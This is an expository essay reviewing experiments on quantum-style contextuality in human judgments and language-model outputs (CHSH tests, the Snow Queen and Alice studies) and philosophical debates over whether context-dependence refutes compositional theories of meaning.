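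The priming words correspond to the four questions in the CHSH design. Students who saw "banana" scored +1 if they took "apple" to mean the fruit, and students who saw "computer" scored +1 if they took it to mean the computer. About 16 students saw each pair with each combination of primes.

Bruza and colleagues called a pair compositional if one joint distribution fitted all four sets of answers. They called a pair non-compositional, without using the CHSH inequality, if the prime for one noun changed how people understood the other. They classed 19 of the 24 pairs as non-compositional, but a statistical test found such changes in only five, and they acknowledged that the test had little power. Even those five are doubtful, because the researchers made 96 comparisons with a threshold that chance alone crosses up to 10% of the time. Eight comparisons crossed it, about as many as chance would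 produce.

Among the pairs whose shares seemed steady, only "battery charge" had a CHSH total above 2, at 2.01. The small changes in its shares raise the limit from 2 to about 2.7.

Pairs like these tend to keep the total close to 2. Suppose people always match the senses, fruit with food and computers with electronics. The two scores then agree for "banana" with "potato" and for "computer" with "circuit", and disagree for the other two combinations. Two average products are +1 and two are −1, which gives a total of exactly 2. A few odd interpretations under one combination of primes, such as a chip that controls an apple's growth, can push the total slightly higher. An invented example by Bruza and colleagues reaches 2.06, but tiny shifts in the shares would cancel that excess.

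Dzhafarov and colleagues applied the correction for direct influence to 23 of the pairs, and all fell short of the limit, by 0.42 to 2.88. For "apple chip", the published figures imply a total of about 2.1 and a limit of about 3.75.

They found no contextuality in perception either. In one experiment, three groups of about 50 people looked at an ambiguous drawing of a staircase, tilted at various angles, and said which surface appeared to be in front. In seven others, participants adjusted dots, circles and flower-like shapes until they matched a target. The researchers used cutoffs to turn these adjustments into two-valued answers. They tried up to 11.7 million ways of choosing the cutoffs for a single design, and none of the results exceeded the limit. They suggested as a working hypothesis that human behavior is never contextual in the strict sense.

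### The Snow Queen

Two years later, one of the same researchers helped to refute that hypothesis. In *Snow Queen is Evil and Beautiful*, Cervantes and Dzhafarov (2017) suspected that the earlier CHSH totals had been too low, so they designed an experiment to make the total as high as possible, using four characters from Hans Christian Andersen's story.

| | Beautiful | Unattractive |
|---|---|---|
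| Kind | Gerda | Old Finn Woman |
| Evil | Snow Queen | Troll |

The 1,799 people who completed the online experiment saw this information. Each then chose one of two characters and whichever of two characteristics fitted that character. For example, about a quarter of them chose between Gerda and the Troll, and between "beautiful" and "unattractive". The correct answers were "Gerda, beautiful" and "Troll, unattractive".

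Gerda, the Snow Queen, "beautiful" and "kind" each score +1, and the alternatives score −1. In three of the four contexts, the two scores in a correct answer always match. In the fourth, where people choose between the Snow Queen and the Old Finn Woman and between "kind" and "evil", the two scores always differ. Correct answers therefore give a CHSH total of 4, the maximum. Whether the data are contextual depends on how much the share of people choosing each option changes between contexts.

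| Answer | Share in one context | Share in the other | Shift in average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gerda | 89% with beautiful or unattractive | 84% with kind or evil | 0.09 |
| Snow Queen | 84% with beautiful or unattractive | 63% with kind or evil | 0.42 |
| Beautiful | 89% with Gerda or Troll | 84% with Snow Queen or Old Finn Woman | 0.10 |
| Kind | 84% with Gerda or Troll | 37% with Snow Queen or Old Finn Woman | 0.93 |

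The shifts add up to 1.55, so the limit is 3.55, and the total of 4 exceeds it by 0.45. These figures leave out the 8% of people whose answers contradicted the story. With them included, the total still exceeds the limit by 0.28 (99.99% confidence interval 0.008 to 0.506), so chance is an unlikely explanation.

In The Animal Acts, most sets of sentences had one obvious best choice, so the popular answers changed from one set to another. In the Snow Queen experiment, every context had two correct answers, and people could keep preferring Gerda to the Troll whichever characteristics were paired with the two characters.

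### Choosing for Alice

In a larger follow-up, *True Contextuality Beats Direct Influences in Human Decision Making*, Basieva, Cervantes and colleagues (2018) asked 6,192 people to make choices for a fictional woman called Alice. Everyone took part in six experiments but saw only one context in each. In the meals experiment, the three choices were soup or salad, a burger or beans, and cake or coffee. Each person made two of these choices and had to pick one high-calorie and one low-calorie option. The survey did not accept any other combination.

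| Experiment | Rule for the two choices | Amount above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Meals | One high-calorie, one low-calorie | 1.36 |
| Clothes | One plain, one fancy | 1.44 |
| Presents | One expensive, one cheap | 1.55 |
| Exercises | One hard, one easy | 1.22 |
| Directions | Two paths as close in direction as possible | 0.76 |
| Colored figures | Two figures of similar color | −0.98 |

The first four experiments carry out the imaginary poll about X, Y and Z, in which any two answers always differ. Direct influence also occurred in them. The share of people who chose cake differed by 31 percentage points depending on whether dessert came with a starter or a main course, while the shares for soup and the burger changed by less than one point. This influence was too small to explain the rest of the pattern. In the experiment with colored figures, the shares changed so much that direct influence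 was enough to explain the pattern.

### Does the rule build in the result?

In all six experiments, the rule fixes the relation between the two answers, so the total is always at its maximum. The data are therefore contextual exactly when the shifts add up to less than 2.

The rule does not guarantee contextuality. Cervantes and Dzhafarov show that changing each share in the Snow Queen experiment by 7 percentage points can remove the contextuality while keeping every answer correct. About two thirds of the tables they simulated with random shares were also non-contextual. The experiment with colored figures is a real example of a non-contextual result. The odds are less reassuring for the four experiments with three choices, because the same calculation for that design finds that two thirds of random tables are contextual.

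The rule leaves open only how people divide between the two permitted pairs in each context. Basieva and colleagues point out that the data would exceed the limit by 2, the maximum, if everyone chose between the pairs by tossing a coin, and would show no contextuality if everyone in a context chose the same pair. A group that does not care which course is fattening therefore shows more contextuality than a group with firm, shared tastes.

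They defend the ban on certain answers by saying that an honest mistake is hard to imagine in so simple a task, and that the Snow Queen experiment gave a positive result with or without the incorrect answers. They compare the instructions to the way physicists prepare a pair of particles. But physicists had to find out whether nature produces correlations that no joint distribution can fit, whereas these experimenters asked participants to produce them. Three courses cannot all differ from one another when each is either high or low in calories, but participants followed the instructions because they saw only two courses at a time.

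### A hidden influence

In *Contextuality in Human Decision Making in the Presence of Direct Influences*, Yearsley and Halliwell (2019) object that people can do the meals task by picking the first course at random and taking the opposite option for the second. This coin-tossing habit can pass for contextuality because the first choice determines the second without changing the share of people who choose each option.

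They write this out as a classical model with six variables. Each of the three courses has two variables, one for each course that can accompany it. Eight combinations of values obey the rule in every context, and each gets a probability of 1/8. The model reproduces the data for people who choose at random, and a version with unequal probabilities fits the real data.

Contextuality-by-Default does not count this model as a non-contextual explanation, because in such an explanation each answer must change as little as possible between contexts. Each starter is chosen equally often with a main course and with a dessert, so a person's choice of starter should never depend on which of the two comes with it, but in the model it differs half the time.

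Physicists can rule out such influences by separating the particles. Yearsley and Halliwell know of no comparable safeguard in psychology, and they doubt that any psychological experiment could establish contextuality conclusively. They accept that researchers may, depending on their aims, prefer a contextual model built only from observed quantities to a non-contextual one with influences nobody can observe.

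Dzhafarov's group had already addressed hidden influences in general. Cervantes and Dzhafarov define a direct influence as a difference in the shares, so in their theory a hidden one is impossible by definition. They also appeal to a "no-conspiracy" principle, and say that the only hidden influences they know of are artificial, theoretical examples that slight modifications would expose.

This reply works less well for the meals task, because the instructions require the influence, so it is not artificial. A slight change to the example does reveal the influence, but in a way that counts against the measure. Suppose people pick the high-calorie option for the first course 35% of the time instead of 50%, and then take the opposite for the second. If each course comes first in one context and second in another, its high-calorie share changes from 35% to 65%. The three shifts add up to 1.8,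 and the amount above the limit falls from 2 to 0.2, even though people are following the same procedure and only their taste in food has changed.

The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Basieva and colleagues say that contextual data are compatible with ordinary psychological models, and they describe one in which each person has an answer in mind for all three courses. The person gives the two answers that were asked for if the rule allows that pair, and otherwise picks a permitted pair at random. With suitable probabilities, this model fits the first four experiments exactly. Basieva and colleagues treat contextuality as a property of the data that any good model must reproduce, not as a rival explanation. The experiments are strong evidence for contextuality as their theory defines it, but they give no reason to think that people make these choices by a quantum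 process.

### One person at a time

These experiments combined the answers of many people. In *True contextuality in a Psychophysical Experiment*, Cervantes and Dzhafarov (2018) looked for contextuality within individuals, so they needed a task in which people could not remember their previous answers. Three participants, including Cervantes, looked at two circles on a screen. Each circle contained a dot, either at the center or four pixels left of, right of, above or below it. The participants reported the position of both dots in at least 20 half-hour sessions of about 380 trials each.

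When a question has five possible answers, the theory divides them into two groups in every possible way, such as "left or up" against the rest, and treats each division as a separate yes-or-no question. The answers to all of these questions must change as little as possible between contexts, which can be impossible even for a single dot. Suppose moving the dot in the other circle makes "left" and "up" each 5 percentage points less common, and "right" and "down" each 5 points more common. The share for "left or right" stays the same, so no answer should enter or leave that group, and a "left" that changes can only become "right". But the share for "left or down" also stays the same, so a "left" that changes can only become "down". Some "left" answers must change, because "left" became less common, and they cannot meet both conditions.

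In general, the data are contextual if at least two answers become more common and at least two become less common. All three participants showed this pattern. A similar earlier experiment, in which people said only whether each dot was in the center, found no contextuality.

This finding is weaker than the word "contextuality" implies. The criterion depends only on answers about one dot, not on how they relate to answers about the other. Any ordinary influence that shifts answers from two positions toward two others will satisfy it.

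The statistics also don't rule out chance. The researchers drew 100,000 random resamples of each participant's data, and every one contained the pattern. But even if the other dot had no effect, chance would make some answers slightly more or less common, and resampling would add further random differences. With so many pairs of contexts to compare, the pattern could easily appear in every resample by luck.

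### Searching collections of text

Aerts's group has repeated its animal test without participants by counting combinations such as "horse whinnies" in collections of text. After positive results in English, Aerts, Geriente and colleagues (2025) ran three searches in Italian, reported in *Bell's Inequalities and Entanglement in Corpora of Italian Language*. Two used a translation of "The Animal Acts", and the other used "The Animal eats the Food". All three CHSH totals were significantly above 2. The researchers conclude that the structure behind these results does not depend on the language.

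They also report that the shares changed systematically with context in their earlier tests, and that the totals often exceeded even the quantum limit of 2.83. As with The Animal Acts, they take this as a sign of stronger entanglement. They think entanglement is how a combination acquires its own meaning from the wider context, a process they call contextual updating.

Ordinary word counts can produce a high CHSH total. A collection of texts might contain "horse whinnies", "horse snorts", "tiger growls" and "cat meows" 100 times each, and no other combination of the test's animals and sounds. Each of the test's four sets of sentences would then contain exactly one of these phrases, so the total would be 4. Yet all the counts fit into one table of four animals and four sounds, which obeys Kolmogorov's axioms. The total exceeds 2 because the test calculates percentages separately for each set,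 using a different part of the table each time.

English and Italian texts may therefore agree because they describe the same facts about animals, such as that horses whinny. Dzhafarov, Kujala and colleagues argue in *On Contextuality in Behavioral Data* (2015) that there is no reason to check the CHSH inequality once the shares are known to differ.

### ChatGPT and Gemini

Aerts and colleagues also gave the animal test to two language models, ChatGPT and Gemini. They first guided each model through the four sets of sentences in a conversation, and both models reached a total of 4. But a single choice from each set cannot show contextuality. To reach 4, a model must change its answer to at least one question between contexts, and each change shifts that question's score by 2, which raises the limit to at least 4.

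The researchers then had each model take the test 81 times, to match the 81 people in the original experiment. They used two versions of the instructions, one of which asked for exploratory answers. ChatGPT's totals were 2.25 and 3.09, and Gemini's were 2.12 and 4, compared with 2.42 for people.

ChatGPT's higher result no longer appears contextual after the correction for direct influence. Its shifts add up to about 4.5, so the limit is about 6.5, more than twice its total of 3.09. Gemini's total of 4 would be contextual only if its shifts added up to less than 2. If Gemini chose the most sensible sentence every time, its shifts would add up to 6, because the preferred animal changes from tiger to cat and both preferred sounds change too.

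Aerts and colleagues do not think changing shares undermine a finding of entanglement. They take the results as evidence that human and artificial cognition have converged on the same quantum organization of meaning. A simpler explanation is that the models learned from human writing which animals make which sounds.

### Separate instances and ten trials

In 2026, Agostino and colleagues reported CHSH totals above 2 in 577 of 1,621 settings, or 36%, using separately run instances of language models. This is surprising if each instance is given only its own question, because two instances that cannot communicate answer independently, even if they have processed the same text. Multiplying the probabilities of their answers therefore gives a joint distribution for all four questions, so the true total cannot exceed 2.

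The remaining possible explanations for the high totals are that an instance received information about the other's question, that the researchers left out some answers, or that the totals are high by chance. If one instance answered both questions, direct influence is also possible, and the totals need the same correction as ChatGPT's.

Chance matters a great deal here because each setting had only ten trials. Suppose each of the four average products comes from ten pairs of answers, and all four contribute equally to the total. If the true total is exactly 2, the observed total will exceed 2 more than 40% of the time. If the true total is 1.6, the observed total will still exceed 2 about a fifth of the time. Placing the minus sign where it gives the highest total would increase both figures. A rate of 36% is therefore possible even if no setting truly exceeds the limit. Repeating the highest-scoring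 settings with several hundred new trials each would show whether any of them do.

### Pronouns and ambiguous phrases

Other work on language does allow for direct influence. Mehrnoosh Sadrzadeh, a computer scientist, and her colleagues studied short phrases in which both the noun and the verb are ambiguous, and concluded that these phrases can be contextual even after correcting for direct influence. Her group later built sentences on a pattern borrowed from quantum physics and filled them with words from the Simple English Wikipedia. They took the probabilities from BERT, a language model that predicts missing words from the text on both sides. About 37 million of the resulting cases were contextual under Contextuality-by-Default, but only about 77,000 were under another method of allowing for direct influence, so how common contextuality appears depends heavily on the method.

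Kumar and colleagues (2026) examined how language models interpret ambiguous pronouns. They also corrected for direct influence and found contextuality in 19% to 52% of cases. This is better evidence than an uncorrected total above 2, and it shows that contextuality, as Dzhafarov's theory defines it, also occurs outside experiments in which people must follow a rule.

But for language models, Yearsley and Halliwell's hidden influence is more than a possibility, because when a model processes a whole passage, its answer about one word can depend on every other word. These models run on ordinary computers, so any contextuality in their answers comes from ordinary computation. Researchers can trace that computation step by step, or compare the model's answers with and without the second pronoun.

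## Does context-dependence refute compositional theories of meaning?

Some researchers take the effects of context as evidence for contextualism about meaning, the view that only a context of use settles what most words contribute to what a speaker says. This seems to conflict with compositionality, the view that the meaning of a phrase is built from the meanings of its parts. If "pet" and "green" have no settled meanings outside a context, it is hard to see what would be combined.

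Contextualists have argued from four kinds of evidence:

- People disagree with one another, and with their own earlier answers, about what a word covers.
- A sentence can be true on one occasion and false on another, although the thing it describes has not changed.
- People seem to build concepts afresh each time they use them.
- In some experiments, no joint distribution fits the answers that people give in different contexts.

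These arguments rely on different premises and concern different kinds of meaning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality in Language* points out that compositionality is a separate thesis for each kind. For example, the stereotype of a pet fish could depend on more than the stereotypes of pets and of fish, even if the set of pet fish depended only on the set of pets and the set of fish.

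### Why expect meanings to combine?

Fodor and Lepore gave the usual argument for compositionality, which starts from two abilities. People can understand new sentences (productivity), and anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John" (systematicity). Both abilities are easy to explain if "John", "Mary" and "loves" contribute the same thing wherever they occur.

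Fodor and Lepore concluded that concepts must be compositional. As Hampton recounts, they added that prototypes are not compositional, because nobody could derive the typical pet fish from the typical pet and the typical fish, so concepts are not prototypes. On their view, "pet fish" applies to whatever is both a pet and a fish, and what people know about typical pet fish is not part of the concept.

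Hampton argues in the opposite direction. He thinks prototypes best explain how people apply words, so he concludes that the meanings of a phrase's parts do not always determine the meaning of the whole. He won't set typicality aside, because it predicts whether people accept sentences such as "a squid is a fish" as true. He also cites Jönsson's 2015 experiment, in which people watched videos of an actor doing two things at once. In one video, he was a typical example of someone smoking but a very atypical example of someone walking. Everyone agreed that he was smoking and 39% agreed that he was walking, but 70% agreed that he was "smoking and walking".

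Fodor and Lepore could reply that these viewers understood the words but answered loosely. But ordinary use is the main evidence for what "walking" means, so Fodor and Lepore would need some other evidence to show which answers were loose.

Productivity does not settle the dispute, because it requires only some general procedure for understanding new phrases. Pooling the properties of two concepts is such a procedure, even if people also draw on world knowledge when they use it.

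### Judgments that vary

In the 1980s, the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou found that people differ considerably over which members of a category are typical, and that they partly change their own rankings within weeks. McCloskey and Glucksberg had already found similar changes in judgments of membership. Inferring contextualism from these findings requires assuming that a change in someone's judgments is a change in the concept's content, and that contents can combine only if they stay the same.

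If context supplies what a word's meaning leaves open, people who share a clear context should agree more. Hampton describes a 2006 study that tested this with eight categories, including fish, furniture and sports. Each category had a list of 24 items, about half of them borderline. Some people classified the items with no context given. Others classified them for something like a mail-order catalogue, where customers needed to find them. The rest imagined advising a government agency, and their instructions stressed that the classification would have important consequences. Everyone repeated the task three to four weeks later.

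Neither added context generally made people agree more with each other or with their own earlier answers. With or without a context, the share of people who accepted an item correlated with its typicality at about 0.95, about as high as the reliability of the measurements allowed. Hampton concludes that missing context cannot fully explain the disagreement.

A court case in 2015 illustrates the same point. The English Bridge Union wanted the funding body Sport England to recognize the card game bridge as a sport, which would have made it eligible for lottery grants. The two sides disagreed even though both knew exactly what the classification was for.

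Disagreement does not stop meanings from combining, either. If one person counts bridge as a sport and another does not, each can still work out what "indoor sport" means from their own understanding of "indoor" and "sport". So can someone who changes their mind between two sessions. Compositionality relates the meaning of a phrase to the meanings its parts have at the time, which need not be stable or shared. Overextension is a more serious problem for the classical rule, because Chater and colleagues found more of it than changes of mind could explain.

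### The painted leaves

Charles Travis is the best-known defender of the argument from sentences whose truth varies with context. Hansen, in *Just What Is It That Makes Travis’s Examples So Different, So Appealing?*, quotes his most discussed example. Pia's Japanese maple has reddish-brown leaves, and she paints them green. She says, "The leaves are green now", and Travis judges that what she says is true. A botanist then phones, seeking green leaves to study leaf chemistry. Pia says that the leaves on her tree are green, and Travis judges that this is false.

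The argument has three premises:

1. The leaves are in the same condition on both occasions.
2. The words have the same meaning on both occasions.
3. Pia says something true on one occasion and something false on the other.

It follows that the meaning of the words and the condition of the leaves do not together determine whether Pia speaks truly.

Travis (1996), in *Meaning's Role in Truth*, explains how the occasion on which a word is used settles what its meaning leaves open. An oven at 140 °C is hot for someone about to remove a rack with bare hands, but not for someone about to bake a pizza. The word "hot" has a stable meaning, since it is for describing things as hot, but that meaning does not determine what counts as hot. People's purposes on the occasion provide the standard.

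Travis therefore accepts that words have stable meanings, and his argument is compatible with those meanings combining. He denies that the combined meaning is true or false by itself. The philosopher Agustin Vicente objects that the examples fit equally well with the view that the meanings of the words themselves change from one occasion to another, which would make the second premise false.

### Do other people share Travis's judgments?

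Hansen questions how Travis presents his cases. Travis tells readers which verdict to expect and puts the contrasting stories side by side, and "now" appears in only one of Pia's two remarks. In a related experiment, Hansen and Emmanuel Chemla used a story by the philosopher J. L. Austin about a man who drives over a child's go-cart. They reversed people's judgments about whether he did so "intentionally" or "deliberately" by reversing the comment that accompanied the story.

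Ziółkowski and Zyglewicz avoided these problems in *Truth-conditional variability of color ascriptions*. Each of their 431 participants read only one story, with no suggested verdict. In the story, Pia said either "These leaves are green" or "These are green". Participants rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that her claim was true.

| Pia's words | Friend needs leaves for a stage set | Friend is studying leaf chemistry |
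|---|---|---|
| "These leaves are green" | 3.63 | 2.52 |
| "These are green" | 3.78 | 2.36 |

The effect of context is clear, but the chemistry ratings were not far below the midpoint of 3, and they varied widely. People were divided over that case, while Travis treats the sentence as plainly false there. In an earlier study, Ziółkowski tested four examples of this kind, about leaves, walls, a kettle and apples, and found the effect only for the leaves. These results only weakly support Travis's claim that most English sentences behave this way.

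The lower row of the table shows the results of a test of Vicente's explanation. He suggested that "leaves" is ambiguous between leaves as they look and leaves as they naturally are, so the effect should disappear without the noun. The effect remained, although readers may have supplied the missing word from the story. After two further studies that addressed this possibility, Ziółkowski and Zyglewicz considered their results preliminary evidence against Vicente's explanation.

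### Rules that take context into account

The philosopher David Kaplan offered the simplest way to reconcile context-dependence with compositionality. The word "I" refers to different people on different occasions, but always to whoever is speaking. This rule is the word's standing meaning, and it determines the word's content in each context. Meaning is still compositional because the rules for the words combine into a rule for the sentence. For example, "I've eaten" is true if and only if the speaker has eaten.

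"Green" does not seem to depend on context the way "I" does, but the philosopher Jason Stanley argued that sentences contain unpronounced places for context to fill. In "Wherever Ana goes, it rains", the place where it rains changes with Ana's travels. Stanley would say that this is because the sentence's grammar contains a silent variable for a place. If "green" came with a similar variable for the part or aspect of a thing that has to be green, the variable would have different values in Pia's two remarks, and the sentence would be no harder to explain than "I've eaten".

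Cappelen and Lepore, in *Radical and Moderate Pragmatics*, think that theorists who add material to sentences in this way, whether silently in the grammar or afterwards in the hearer's mind, have no principled place to stop. "Steel isn't strong enough" seems incomplete because it leaves open what steel is not strong enough for. But "Steel isn't strong enough to support the roof" leaves open for how long, at what temperature and with how much steel. If such gaps make the shorter sentence incomplete, they make the longer one incomplete too. They therefore let context affect truth conditions only where the form of the words or the grammar requires it. Stanley would reply that his variables meet this condition, so his disagreement with them is partly about grammar.

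### A minimal literal meaning

Cappelen and Lepore test Travis's position with the sentence "Smith weighs 80kg". Smith has been dieting, and the scale shows 80 kg when he steps on it undressed before breakfast. Later, at work, a friend who uses the sentence to report the diet's success seems to speak truly, even though Smith is now wearing a heavy overcoat and has eaten an enormous lunch. Someone who utters the same sentence at the same moment, as Smith is about to enter an elevator that can take only 80 kg more, seems to speak falsely.

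Cappelen and Lepore ask whether anyone could truly say "Smith weighs 80 kg" when he does not. They know of no such case. If there is none, the sentence "Smith weighs 80 kg" is true if and only if Smith weighs 80 kg, just as its words suggest. It does not have to specify how to weigh him, because what makes a sentence true differs from how anyone could find out whether it is true.

Travis gives what seems to be such a case. A squash ball flattens briefly as it rebounds. Someone studying the rebound who says "The ball is round" at that moment speaks falsely. But Alf, explaining to a newcomer what shape squash balls are, can say the same words of the same ball and speak truly. The person studying the rebound can therefore say both that Alf spoke truly and that the ball was not round.

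Defenders of a minimal literal meaning can reply that Alf's words were strictly false but told the newcomer something true and useful. The ratings for the painted leaves don't show whether this reply is correct, since people may disagree with a claim because it is false or because it is misleading.

Cappelen and Lepore also argue that Travis's position undermines itself. He says that leaves may count as green on one occasion and not on another. If so, "Smith weighs 80 kg" is true in a context if and only if Smith counts, in that context, as weighing 80 kg. All competent speakers seem to follow this general rule, so Cappelen and Lepore see no reason to deny that it is part of the sentence's meaning.

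The rule looks like Kaplan's rule for "I", but to apply Kaplan's rule a hearer only has to know who is speaking. To judge what counts as green, a hearer has to understand what people are trying to do, and Travis thinks no finite list of facts about the context could replace that understanding. Cappelen and Lepore may be right that meaning and context together determine truth, and Travis may also be right that nobody can write out in advance how they do it.

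The philosopher Emma Borg, another defender of minimal meaning, holds that a sentence's words and grammar are enough to give it a literal content, which a hearer can recover without guessing at the speaker's aims. She treats what the speaker conveys as a separate matter. *Semantic content and utterance context* describes the basic dispute as between theorists who think standing meanings support complete contents and those who think complete contents always depend on the context of utterance.

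Borg's view fully preserves composition, but it would leave most of what people communicate outside the part of meaning that composes. If "The leaves are green" has the same literal content in both of Pia's remarks, then it has the same truth value in both, and something other than that content has to explain why her remark helps a stage designer and misleads a botanist.

### Adjusting first and combining afterwards

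The philosopher François Recanati accepts that context adjusts the meanings of ordinary words, even where the grammar has no place for it. He denies that this conflicts with composition. In the story about the stage set, the hearer adjusts "green" to something like "green on the surface" and then combines the adjusted meaning with "leaves" in the usual way. If adj(w) is the meaning of the word w after adjustment, and f is the rule for joining an adjective to a noun, the content of "green leaves" is

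f(adj(green), adj(leaves)).

This explains how a hearer can understand new sentences, provided that people can adjust the meanings of words in new ways. They plainly can, but Recanati's account relies heavily on that ability. A theory with only f would not predict how anyone understands Pia, so whether his account explains productivity depends on whether the adjustments follow any general principles.

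### Concepts made for the occasion

In *Ad hoc cognition*, the psychologists Casasanto and Lupyan (2011) ask how, if concepts and word meanings are stable, people can use them so flexibly. They suggest that the stability may be an illusion and that "no idea is ever the same twice", because people construct every concept and word meaning anew each time they use it.

The claim is much broader than the term "ad hoc" originally implied. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, an ad hoc category was at first one that cuts across the usual groupings of things, such as "things to save from a burning house", which might include children, photographs and cash. Researchers only later applied the term to the way people represent all categories, including ordinary ones such as birds. In 2026, Panos Athanasopoulos and two colleagues used the broader idea to reinterpret research on whether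 a person's language influences how they think.

Aerts's group reached a similar view through the mathematics of quantum theory. Gabora and Aerts describe a concept as a source of potential that needs a context to take any definite form. They compare the concept to an apple and the context to a knife, and the angle of the cut determines which face is exposed. For example, "egg" is close to "sun" when the eggs are sunny side up, but far from it when they are scrambled.

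Gabora and Aerts cite the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, who developed prototype theory and later worked with them. In her view, concepts take part in situations and do not merely identify things in them. The psychologist Lance Rips used the name "No Peeking Principle" for the idea that a theory of combination should not have to draw on knowledge of the world. Gabora and Aerts hold that it must draw on such knowledge, because they think a concept has no core that can be described apart from every context.

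People can use concepts flexibly and still draw on something stable. Casasanto and Lupyan themselves say that the details of a concept depend on how retrieval cues interact with the context, and retrieval requires something in memory to retrieve. If people built concepts from nothing, the word "egg" would be no better than "lamp" at bringing breakfast to mind. A temporary concept can therefore come from lasting knowledge, and the disagreement is partly about which of the two to call the concept.

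The philosopher Edouard Machery gives the lasting part a more definite role, holding that some of what people know about a category comes to mind by default, whatever the context. A 1982 experiment by Barsalou supports this view. People were about equally quick to confirm that a skunk smells whether or not the sentence they had just read made smell relevant, but they were quicker to confirm that a basketball floats if the sentence had made floating relevant. Smell seems to belong to the default knowledge about skunks, while people retrieve the fact about basketballs only when they need it.

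If word meanings have a default core, they are not wholly new on every occasion, but they may still not compose. People presumably think of a lion as alive by default, yet they drop that assumption when they understand "stone lion". Conversely, concepts made for the occasion can still compose, as Recanati's account shows. Compositional theories face a difficulty when people choose what "pet" contributes to "pet fish" because they have already understood the whole phrase. The adjusted parts then determine the meaning of the whole, but only because people have worked backwards from the whole to the parts.

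### How little compositionality requires

The computer scientist Zadrozny, in *From compositional to systematic semantics*, proved that a compositional theory can reproduce any assignment of meanings at all. One of his examples is "high seas", which means the open sea and has little to do with height. We can make it compositional by giving "high" a new meaning that works like a lookup table:

- With "wall", the table gives a wall that is high.
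- With "seas", it gives the open sea.

If the meaning of "high" includes a table that gives a phrase meaning for each noun, then the meaning of "high seas" is a function of the meanings of "high" and "seas", because looking up "seas" in the table gives the right answer. Any other phrase can have its own entry.

In the general version, m(s) is whatever we decide the expression s should mean. Zadrozny showed that there is always a second assignment, μ, such that for all expressions s and t,

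μ(s followed by t) = μ(s) applied to μ(t), and μ(s) applied to s = m(s).

The equation on the left makes the new meanings compositional, and the one on the right recovers the original meaning of every expression. Zadrozny later pointed out in *Minimum Description Length and Compositionality* that the same method could assign meanings to single letters and compute the meaning of every sentence from its spelling.

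Contextualists can't refute compositionality with examples of words whose meaning changes from phrase to phrase, because a big enough table can list them all. But their opponents gain very little from a principle that no language could violate.

Westerståhl (1998), in *On Mathematical Proofs of the Vacuity of Compositionality*, replied that such proofs avoid the real question. In practice, semanticists test for compositionality by substitution: swapping one expression for another with the same meaning should never change the meaning of a larger expression. Zadrozny's tables pass this test by giving different meanings to expressions that we had considered synonymous. Westerståhl showed that a one-line definition does the same, by making the new meaning of every expression a pair of the expression itself and its old meaning. No two expressions then have the same meaning, so the test can never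 fail.

One of his examples shows how composition can genuinely fail. "A man is walking in the park" is true in the same circumstances as "It isn't the case that every man isn't walking in the park", but "He whistles" makes sense only after the first sentence. If the meaning of a sentence is only its truth conditions, composition fails here. Semanticists responded with theories in which a sentence's meaning also includes what it introduces for later sentences to refer to. Like Zadrozny's tables, these theories change what meanings are, but they also explain how pronouns work in sentences nobody has yet considered.

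Lappin and Zadrozny, in *Compositionality, Synonymy, and the Systematic Representation of Meaning*, answered that a version of the tables does give the same meaning to any two expressions that people can swap everywhere without making a difference. If swapping them sometimes makes a difference, no compositional theory can treat them as synonymous. In their view, Westerståhl was adding a requirement to the usual definition. Both sides accept that the bare definition permits almost anything, but they disagree about whether it captures what semanticists had in mind.

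### Limits that give the principle content

Zadrozny himself showed how to give the principle content by restricting the functions that may combine meanings. In his example, we can build the numeral 534 by putting a 4 after 53. Its value is then 10 × 53 + 4, and the same formula works for every numeral. If we instead build it by putting a 5 in front of 34, we need 5 × 100 + 34, while putting a 5 in front of 4 needs 5 × 10 + 4. Zadrozny proved that when digits are put in front, no single polynomial, a formula using only addition and multiplication, can compute the value of the whole from the values of the two parts.

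Westerståhl's test gives an even stronger result, which is that no function, however complicated, can compute the value of every numeral in Zadrozny's grammar from the values of its parts. The grammar allows numerals to begin with zero, so "4" and "04" have the same value, but putting a 5 in front of them produces 54 and 504.

An easy repair is to include a numeral's number of digits in its meaning, along with its value. When a digit is put in front of a numeral, the new value is that digit multiplied by 10 once for every digit in the original numeral, plus the original value. Like a lookup table, this enriches the meanings of the parts, but one extra piece of information covers infinitely many numerals. Zadrozny later proposed defining compositional semantics as the simplest semantics that obeys the principle, which would favor this kind of repair over a table.

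The same standard applies to "pet fish". A theory that lists a special contribution of "pet" for every noun is compositional in name only, and a hearer could not use it to interpret a new phrase. A theory would succeed if it instead added a few facts about each word and used them to predict what many new phrases mean. Emergent features, such as the idea that pet birds live in cages, are the hardest cases for such a theory.

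Lappin and Zadrozny think that semanticists valued compositionality mainly because they confused it with having any systematic theory. They describe theories that assign an ambiguous sentence a set of possible readings, from which the context selects one. For example, "Every student read a book" can mean that they all read the same book or that each read some book or other. Lappin and Zadrozny call these theories systematic but not compositional. However, if the readings of the parts and the grammar determine the whole set, then the set is compositional, even though the choice of one reading from it is not.

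### Do contextual answers show that meanings are indeterminate?

Researchers have found some sets of answers, including answers about ambiguous phrases, that no joint distribution fits even after allowing for direct influence. Some conclude that a word has no definite meaning until somebody interprets it. This argument from contextual data does not depend on any particular example of a shift in meaning.

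The word "bat" can mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment. Kitto and Bruza's *Meaning in context* represents it as a superposition that a context resolves. In free-association data, "ball" brings "bat" to mind 19% of the time and "cave" does so 6% of the time, which the paper represents as two different superpositions. But the same figures are ordinary conditional probabilities, and a dictionary with two separate entries for "bat" explains why context matters.

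They also asked people to interpret "boxer bat", in which "boxer" can mean a fighter or a dog. The 34 people in the main groups first saw a priming word, such as "vampire", and another ten saw only a number. Kitto and Bruza predicted the unprimed group's answers by assuming that the two senses were independent for any given prime and that the four primes were equally likely. The prediction failed, partly because three of the ten unprimed people chose a combination of senses that none of the primed people chose. The groups were very small, and Kitto and Bruza called for more data. The comparison also assumes that people who see no prime behave like an even mixture of people who see each of the four, and there is no reason why they should, even if every word has definite meanings.

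Later tests of contextuality avoid that assumption, so they provide a better basis for the argument, which runs as follows:

1. If words have definite meanings before anyone interprets them, and people's answers report those meanings, then one joint distribution fits the answers in all contexts.
2. For some sets of answers, no joint distribution fits.
3. Therefore, words have no definite meanings before anyone interprets them.

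The conclusion does not follow, because the data show only that at least one of the opening premise's two conditions is false. Words may have definite meanings that the answers do not reflect.

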